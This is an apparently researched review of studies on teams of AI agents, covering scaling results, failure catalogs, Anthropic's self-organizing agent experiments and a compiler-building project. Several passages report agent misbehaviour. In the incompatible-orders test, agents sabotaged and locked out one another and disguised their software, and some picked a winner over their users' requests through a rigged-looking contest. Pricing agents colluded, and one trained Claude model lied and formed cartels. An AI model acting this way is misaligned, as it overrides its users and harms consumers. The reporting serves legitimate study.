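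That comparison depends on very few games, since teams of five solved only four of the 25 even once. The last column below shows the result of applying the study's best-of-k formula to its single-agent success counts.

| Game | Single-agent successes in 64 trials | Best of 5 | Team of 5 | Best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 20% | 52% |
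| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% | 52% |

On LP85 the team achieved something that no separate attempt did. On AR25 and SB26, 33 separate agents would have done far better than the team of five. The averages match only because these differences cancel out. The figure of 33 is also sensitive to single results, since one fewer success on AR25 or SB26 would have made it 64, and one more would have made it about 26. The claim that communication helped is well supported, especially by LP85 and FT09, but the number of separate agents needed to match the team is much less certain.

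Each agent had the same limit on game actions whether it worked alone or in a team, but reasoning and messages didn't count toward that limit. As a result, the teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. The extra tokens don't account for the teams' advantage, because pools of 13 and 33 separate agents had to write 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. On LP85 and SB26, Park and colleagues also gave one agent the action budget of all five, and it did worse than the team. When they instead divided one agent's budget among five, the team did worse than the single agent. Separate agents also led until each had written roughly 400,000 tokens.

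The second task was to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The researchers ran 60 agents alone and another 60 in teams of three, each for up to three hours. The best team filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best single agent filled 88.3%. The best published result had been 89.4%, achieved by four agents. In runs of up to 72 hours, the best teams of four again beat the best single agents, by 0.922 to 0.893 with one model and 0.910 to 0.891 with another. All these scores come from the best runs, so they don't show how a typical team performs.

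In the winning three-hour run, the agents built on one another's work, according to the log. One agent proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most filled cells, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent, working from the message in the log without reading the code, wrote a more thorough version that ran within the two-second limit. A third added credit for touching the walls of the box. The strongest agent working alone had tried the same basic idea but did not get as far with it.

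In the third task, teams of four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognizes at least 99.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits. The best team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human-written program. The agents never saw the test images, but they could submit repeatedly and learn whether they had passed, so some of their choices may have been fitted to that test set. This weakens the comparison with the human-written program more than the comparison with the separate agents.

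### When sharing beats repetition

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task requires several improvements in sequence. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, and agent B would need four and two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share each improvement as soon as either finds it, A supplies the first after one hour and B the second two hours later, so the team finishes in three. In general, with X the time agent i needs for stage j,

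time for best of k = the smallest, over agents, of (the sum of X over stages)

time for a team = the sum, over stages, of (the smallest X over agents)

A team that shares improvements can never take longer than agents working separately, so long as its agents can recognize an improvement, pass it on without losing time or effort, and keep searching in different directions. The team's advantage grows quickly with the number of improvements needed. Suppose a task needs ten improvements, each found by a random search that lasts one hour on average, and four agents have five hours each. Under the model, at least one of four separate agents finishes about 12% of the time, while a sharing team finishes more than 99% of the time. But if all four always pursue the same idea, they progress no faster than one agent and finish about 3% of the time, which is worse than not communicating. Real agents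 don't search this neatly, and the researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

With a single stage, the two formulas are the same and sharing has no benefit. That may be why the method failed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official checker runs only after the agents have finished. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two separate agents and 52.5% for one agent. Each pair also had to submit one joint result, while the separate agents had two chances. With only two trials of the communicating pairs, the 1.7-point gap is too small to show that communication did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

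### Five ways to organize the same models

Park and colleagues tested one way of organizing agents on tasks with good feedback. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison and found no average benefit from teams. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one form of organization and one of six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

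One form was a single agent. In "independent" teams, agents worked without communicating and a final step combined their outputs. "Centralized" teams had a lead agent, and "decentralized" teams debated as equals. "Hybrid" teams had a lead agent but also let the other agents exchange some messages. The table gives the range of reported changes in success relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Change with a team |
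|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% (independent) to +81% (centralized) |
| Web research | 32% | −35% (independent) to +9% (decentralized) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% (centralized) to +2% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% (independent) to +6% (decentralized) |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% (independent) to −2% (hybrid) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% (independent) to −39% (hybrid) |

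The average change was −0.3%, but very few cases were close to that average. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. The crafting tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. Centralized teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only one agent had necessary work to do.

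Some of the smaller differences mean little. The command-line and software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the 2% gain for independent teams on command-line tasks is about one extra success in 160 attempts across eight models.

The poor results of the independent teams are also not evidence against best of k, because those teams joined their agents' outputs without comparing them or voting to select an answer. Kim and colleagues also divided the budget among team members, so each had fewer steps than the single agent. They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

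The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict performance. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, meaning that it accounted for about 37% of the variation among configurations it had not been fitted to. Replacing a general index of model ability with the models' own single-agent scores raised this to 0.413. Most of the statistical model's predictive power has little to do with teamwork, since a much simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The full version has the highest, and therefore worst, score on AIC, a standard measure that penalizes needless complexity, although the study presents that version as the best.

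The model was better at choosing a form of organization. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% expected from random choice. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would choose for a new kind of task.

The study's best-known rule, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, comes from the same model. The model estimates the effect of adding agents as 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which is a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is so uncertain that it could be negative, and the threshold changes with it. Some results also don't fit the rule. Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single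 agent was well above the threshold, and centralized teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where it was below. The rule describes a plausible tendency, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement and a team still has to coordinate.

### Teams that learn, and teams that people design

In both of these studies, people decided how the team was organized. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) instead had a model develop the organization from experience. The first team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team practiced on 15 mathematics problems, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed new ways of working, such as having two members recheck any step the third disagreed with. The software tested these strategies on other practice problems and kept up to ten. For each new problem, the team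 ran every strategy that had been kept, and o3-mini chose among the resulting answers.

Over five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7%, against 48.8% for its strongest member. When that member worked through all the strategies alone, at about the same total cost, it reached 58.7%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on teamwork among different models. A team of three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies reached 56.0%. Splitting the work among copies of one model thus gained nothing over the single agent using all the strategies, and only the team of different models did better. In one case, all three members began with wrong answers, but o3-mini found the right method and miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

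The team also beat the 59.0% that a perfect selector would have scored by choosing among the members' separate answers. Pappu and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion creates solutions no member could reach independently. But the selector apparently had only three answers to choose from, one from each member, while the team had up to ten candidates. A perfect selector choosing from ten or more separate answers would be harder to beat and closer to best of k.

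A second team, trained and tested on questions of general knowledge and logic, did not repeat the first team's success. It scored 72.8%, while its strongest member, working alone with the strategies, scored 72.1%. At least one of the team's candidate answers was correct on 87.9% of problems, so on about 15% of problems it produced a correct answer but did not choose it.

To find out why, the researchers showed ten other models pairs of the teams' solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often they identified the right one. Across the eight benchmarks, the easier it was to recognize correct work, the more the team improved on its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is the most direct evidence that teams gain most where correct work can be recognized, but it is only a correlation over eight points. Five points come from one team and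 three from the other, so differences between the teams could account for part of it. The gains also include any benefit from extra computing. On the 2026 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, the team beat its strongest member by 29 points, but by less than 3 when that model was run at equal cost.

In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), people organized the agents, drawing on research about human management. On 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 (35%) independently, 13 (57%) as a team of four and 18 (78%) in a phased organization. In the phased version, the system explores alternatives to its first line of reasoning, and a team checks each promising answer. With so few problems, chance could easily produce the gap between 8 and 13, but is unlikely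 to produce the gap between 8 and 18. In another test, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 points.

Because this work used a recent model, it helps test the common expectation that careful design will matter less as models improve. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design agent organizations much as they build companies, but now thinks models can learn to organize work themselves, as they learned to plan their own steps (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026). The mathematics results show that a designed structure could still make a large difference to a 2026 model's performance, at least on problems where the model often fails. They don't show whether the same agents would have found an equally good structure if asked.

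### How teams fail, and what newer models changed

The best-known catalog of team failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). For its first version, expert readers studied five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The dataset later grew to 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The 14 kinds fall into three groups: poor design of the task or the roles, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and failure to check the result. Clearer roles and better direction alone did not eliminate these failures, and Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough either.

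*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams that estimate probabilities. In one, agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Newer models still fail in these ways, though not equally often. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalog to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 3 Flash failed least often and answered most accurately. Mistakes in checking were strongly associated with failure of the whole task, and this association is informative because the study included successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent catalog, covers only runs that ended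 in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often teams make the same mistakes and still succeed.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted faults in chains of arithmetic that Claude agents had to complete. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all recovered every time from a faulty tool. None ever recovered when the fault was misleading material in the agent's context or a step taken too early. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still there. The chains are artificial, but the pattern fits the older catalog. Unlike a failed tool, which usually returns an error message, a wrong statement from another agent looks like any other statement.

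### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict between Park and colleagues and Kim and colleagues comes from how they divided resources. Each member of Park's teams had as large an action budget as an agent working alone, whereas the members of Kim's teams shared one budget. When Park and colleagues divided a single budget five ways, their teams also lost to agents working alone. There is therefore little reason to split a fixed, modest budget among many agents, but if the budget already covers several full attempts, letting the agents communicate may give better results. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), where agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as more were added.

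Whether agents have anything worth sharing depends on the structure of the task. Financial research splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, and packing advances through improvements that others can build on. A three-step crafting job has neither feature. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) bases the choice between a team and a single agent on two quantities: how much worse one agent performs as the material it must track grows, and how much is lost each time an agent hands work to another. A team does better when the first loss is larger. On a bookkeeping task, measuring these quantities beforehand was enough to predict whether the team or the single agent would win, and the team's success rate to within 9 percentage points. Tran and Kiela's equal-budget study is consistent with this, since teams became competitive when the researchers degraded the single agent's context.

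Feedback determines whether a team can use what its members share. In the packing task, agents could use scores to choose which ideas to adopt, and Pappu's teams tended to gain more when their judges were better at recognizing correct solutions. But a reliable checker does not guarantee a gain. *PACE* cites work by Ann and colleagues that found that interaction hurt performance at equal budgets even on tasks scored by a checker. A higher total also does not prove greater efficiency. Park and colleagues report that in Anthropic's vulnerability search, coordinating agents found more flaws than separate agents but used about as many tokens per flaw in the area both had searched.

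Finally, a team can outperform a single agent only if the single agent's work leaves room for improvement. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared single agents with teams at designing power systems for eight regions, using GPT-6.1 Sol for both. Both produced acceptable plans every time. The plans cost the same in five regions, and the team's plan cost slightly more in the other three.

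## Experiments on groups of agents that must organize themselves

Most teams in the controlled comparisons received rules for working together, such as a lead agent or a log with numbered slots. In other experiments, the agents get a task and a place to talk, and do most of the organizing themselves. The broadest set of these experiments is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by the company's Frontier Red Team in August 2026. Each group consisted of copies of one Claude model, and the researchers repeated several tests with different models. The oldest were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer models included Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

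### Searching for flaws in software

The easiest way to find security flaws with agents is to have each one work alone on its own piece of code. Anthropic compared this with a group of 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All 45 had the same prompt, to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The 45 agents built tools for themselves and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw without being assigned to them.

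The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. (A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41.) But the group had about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere in the 15 projects, while the separate agents were told to look only in certain core directories. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories.

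| Search | Flaws | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
| Separate agents, core directories | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable when they search the same area. These rounded figures still put the group somewhat ahead, and they understate its efficiency because the 27 million tokens include those it spent outside the core directories. But 21 flaws is a small count, and another run could easily have produced 15 or 28. Most of the group's apparent lead comes from its bigger budget and its freedom to look where flaws were easier to find. A test that gave separate agents the same freedom would show how much the forum contributed.

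The separate agents found 21 flaws, but the group also found 12 of those, so the separate agents added only nine to the group's 266. Anthropic still takes the small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson also considers the results similar after adjusting for tokens used. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, however, because many agents working at once can do more before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for.

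### Building a game

Coordination is harder when agents build a large program than when they search for flaws, because one agent's change can break another's work. To test this kind of coordination, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game played in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. The groups worked for 12 hours.

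The researchers tracked merge rate and code sharing. An agent proposes a change to the shared code by opening a pull request, and the change is added only when someone merges it. The merge rate is the fraction of pull requests merged by the end of the run. Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that others also write. An agent's score for each file is the proportion written by other agents, and its overall score is an average that gives more weight to files where it wrote a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.1 and 0.9 on those files, and its overall score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each of ten files would score 0.9 overall.

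Merge rates fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

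Low code sharing isn't necessarily a failure. Human programmers also divide large programs into parts with separate owners, so that they get in each other's way less. Whether the division works depends on whether the parts fit together, which neither measure captures. The games don't settle the question either, because every group produced a bad one. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and says that the models need considerable human direction for such work. The experiment therefore shows that Sonnet 5 agents worked together differently, but not that this led to a better game.

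Specifying how the agents should organize made little difference. The basic prompt told them to form teams. A second version named the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Extra roles had seemed to help MetaGPT in 2023, though on far smaller programs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, offer one reason why roles may not help. In their simulations, agents with fixed roles did well when the assignment was very clear, and also when it was so vague that they had to adapt. They did worst in between, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles. "Make a fantasy game", with a list of departments, arguably falls in that middle range.

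### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at the same moment, and 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic saw similar convergence elsewhere. Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half of its members built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another and picked different projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

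The same tendency does more damage when agents compete for something scarce than when they duplicate a branch name, which is easy to fix. In another test, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Nearly all the requests were wasted because every agent had a reason to ask more often and did so.

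Similar choices can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. If sellers with equal costs compete fully, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to about cost. Each agent was told to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Huang and colleagues also found that sellers drifted into collusion without being told to, and that warnings against it often failed to stop them. Similar choices hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same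 time, which ruined their joint score.

The agents in these examples were copies of one model and began with nearly the same information, which made similar choices especially likely. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in actual use, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. That is plausible, but the tests had no human groups for comparison, and people also sometimes act alike, as when many visit a ticket website as soon as sales open. Testing groups that mix models from several companies would be a useful check. In the mathematics experiments by Pappu and colleagues, dividing the work helped a mixed team but not a team of copies.

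### Facts that only one agent has

One reason to use a group is that its members may know different things. Psychologists test how well people combine such knowledge with "hidden profile" tasks, and Anthropic adapted these for groups of four agents. For example, the four members of a hiring panel might all know the same three good points about candidate A, which makes A look like the obvious choice. But each also knows something the others don't, and these facts together show that candidate B is better. To choose correctly, the members have to share their private facts and give enough weight to the ones they hear from others.

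Groups of each model completed 400 episodes, in which they discussed two options and then voted. Mythos 5 groups gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups had trouble pooling the information rather than judging it. The other models' scores were close to chance, since four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time (5 in 16). The combination of discussion and misleading shared facts left the weakest models below that rate.

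Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members with other information don't mention it or don't insist on it. The simulations by Huang and colleagues suggest that having a moderator may not solve the problem. When agents deliberated repeatedly, the majority could prevail even if the moderator had initially disagreed with it.

Agents also need to recognize when a source is wrong. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped and the false ones eventually contradicted the true ones. When choosing routes, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lying increased, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. This tests one agent's judgment rather than a group's organization, but together with the hidden-profile result, it suggests that Mythos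 5 is better than the earlier models at judging which reports to believe, and isn't simply more trusting or more suspicious.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic gave agents goals that could not all be met, in an experiment based on behavior it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model, each on its own machine, to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

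Agents on every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own software to keep it running. The conflict ended differently depending on the model. Anthropic classified an ending as force if one agent locked the others out, passivity if all but one gave up, and a truce if all three agreed to a resolution.

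Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. But in some Mythos episodes one agent won by force and then undid its work, so the final outcomes do not show all of the fighting. Anthropic found that more capable agents were not reliably better at avoiding conflict and could use force sooner.

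In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide, which is probably the best outcome possible with three contradictory orders. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, proposed criteria that looked neutral but were likely to favor Rust, and the other two gave up their users' requests when they lost. The agents thus made a choice that belonged to the users, which is a stronger objection than the one raised in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. The post objects that this kind of truce leaves two of the three users without what they asked for, but at most one of them could have had it anyway. The 98% figure combines both kinds of truce, so it doesn't show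 how often the agents deferred to people.

The conflict rates are also a poor guide to how often agents would conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers chose orders that clashed and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. A company could prevent much of this conflict with ordinary permissions, or by telling each agent who else was working on the program.

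### Tasks that need several agents

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each needing 3 to 20 agents. A program checks the result, whereas Anthropic's game had no agreed test of success. In one of the simplest tasks, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead to make a staff. Agents take turns, with one action each per round and a limit of 25 to 55 rounds. They cannot see one another's observations or past actions, so they have to coordinate by chat.

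People decide more in this experiment than they did for Anthropic's groups. They assign each agent's role, skills, starting place and equipment, and write a guide to the recipes and locations it will need. The agents still have to work out who should do what next, when to hand things over and where to meet. Gemini 3 Flash groups succeeded on 52% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 45%, GPT-5 Mini on 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B on 20%. In 27% of the tasks, none of the four models succeeded. All four are small or older, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

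Shu and colleagues also changed the conditions for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Normal group | 52.0% |
| One agent sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |
| One agent has every role and item | 28.6% |
| Group without messages | 22.9% |
| Group without messages, but with a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Random actions | 5.7% |

With 100 tasks, every success rate would be a whole percentage, so figures such as 28.6% must come from a smaller set, probably the 35 tasks that Shu and colleagues used for other tests (10 out of 35 is 28.6%). The normal group solved 54.3% of those, so the main comparison holds, and messages clearly helped. The lone agent's score is harder to interpret because, with one action per round, it would have had far fewer actions in total than a group. The written plan appeared to reduce the score by only about two tasks, which is too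 few to support the explanation that agents fail when they can't revise a plan together.

The written guides mattered almost as much as the messages. Without them, the group's success on the smaller set fell from 54.3% to 29.4%. GPT-5 Mini agents sent 44 messages per task and Gemini agents 11, but the extra messages did not bring more success. Among 61 communication errors in the Gemini runs, the most common kind, at 38%, was a message about something already done or known, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had made the staff.

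Shu and colleagues reported that less than a third of the actions taken by the best model, Gemini, contributed to success. They had a language model trace backward from the final action to those that made it possible, then calculated the fraction of all actions on that path. A failed task scored zero, even if its early steps had been useful. In the Gemini groups' successful runs, about 61% of actions contributed, and multiplying that by the 52% success rate gives almost exactly the reported 0.32. The low score therefore mostly reflects the groups' failure on nearly half the tasks.

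### Groups with no common goal

Some experiments study what agents do together when they have no assigned goal. The simplest tests whether they come to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The prompt did not ask for agreement, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

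Let m be the difference between the numbers of agents holding the two options, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, expresses how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first option, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent asked to choose again picks that option 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2, the agent picks it 69% of the time, and the majority tends to grow. The turning point is β = 1. Complete agreement takes a stronger pull, of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

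In most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 under a narrower title, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. This title is more accurate, since a short program that counts the choices and copies the majority would do at least as well at any size. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

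Agreement is less reliable in a slightly harder game. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had agents exchange messages and try to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one number to another. Even without hostile agents, the groups did not reliably reach a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls or timeouts. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up preprints to De Marzo's work suggest that the tendency to follow the majority can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

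*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) placed 100 agents in a simulated economy modeled on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents could work, shop and talk, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers analyzed 91 runs and accounted for every rupee. Most runs covered two simulated weeks, and one covered 26 weeks.

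The agents kept the town running but hardly adjusted to change. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold but total wages stayed flat. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 97% of the money nearly two weeks later. They spent an estimated 3% to 4% of it, while human households spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The setup may explain some of this, because every item began with a price and nothing prompted owners to reconsider it. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this.

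The agents also kept trying to start conversations, although at least 94% of the attempts failed, mostly because the researchers had limited how many conversations an agent could join. Thousands of error messages explained the limit, but the agents did not measurably change their behavior. Replacing the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the test used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed one.

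### Whether newer models cooperate or keep apart

The game-building results could mean that newer models avoid conflict mainly by working separately. That explanation fits Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents stayed in their own files. It cannot explain how Mythos 5 did so well on the hidden-profile task, where an agent has to use what the others know. But Anthropic did not include Mythos 5 in the game-building test, so the results don't show whether Mythos 5, the best model at pooling facts, can also write shared code.

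The improvement may also come from particular training rather than greater general ability. Anderson says that Claude began to lie and form cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and to run businesses. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. If cooperation depends on such training choices, a later model could be more capable but worse at working with others.

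The clearest evidence that newer models do more than stay out of each other's way comes from *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents had separate tasks but had to share one machine to run anything. The agents bid for machine time with a limited supply of credits, could negotiate in private, and then voted on who should go first. After each task, they wrote a report that they could use in the next. The study covered eight models and more than 1,500 recorded runs.

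Agents on newer, stronger models made more lasting arrangements, such as taking turns at going first. They sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep a promise. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". These arrangements depended on memory carried over from earlier tasks. Under these arrangements, some pairs also favored each other over a third agent whose claim was just as good.

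*SCARCE* gave its agents an auction, private messages and a vote, none of which the agents in Anthropic's job-queue test had. The agents in *SCARCE* made their own rules, but within an institution that people had designed. Older and cheaper models relied more on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. When several jobs are waiting for one machine, that rule gives the lowest average wait, so the newer models' more elaborate arrangements were not necessarily better for the group.

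## Large software projects written by agent teams

In two other projects from early 2026, agent teams worked on a compiler and a web browser. Published standards describe in detail how these programs should behave, whereas the fantasy games that Anthropic's groups built had no agreed test of success. Anyone could download the compiler and the browser and try them, so claims about these projects are easier to check than most claims about agent teams. In both projects, people kept improving the tests and instructions as they saw where the agents failed.

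### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code in Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom.

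The team had no lead agent, and its members communicated only through a shared code repository. Each agent went through the same cycle:

1. The scaffold starts a session in a new container, an isolated environment with no trace of earlier work, and the agent gets its own copy of the repository.
2. The agent reads the notes that earlier sessions left and picks a problem, usually the next obvious one.
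3. It claims the problem by adding a small text file, the lock, to a folder of current tasks. If another agent has already claimed it, Git, the program that manages the repository, forces the second agent to pick something else.
4. It writes and tests a change in its own copy.
5. It fetches the other agents' changes, resolves any conflicts and sends the combined code back to the shared repository.
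6. It deletes the lock file, and the scaffold starts a new session.

This cycle works well when there are many separate faults to fix. At first, each agent could take a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each could try to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was effectively a single task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

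Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. The new version used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the files given to the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could return some of those files to GCC and try again. If exactly one of 64 files caused the failure, returning half of the remaining suspects to GCC each time would find it in six steps. Because agents were testing different files, they could fix different bugs at once. The agents made the repairs, but a person had worked out how to divide the job, and the method required a finished C compiler to compare against.

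### Tests in place of a supervisor

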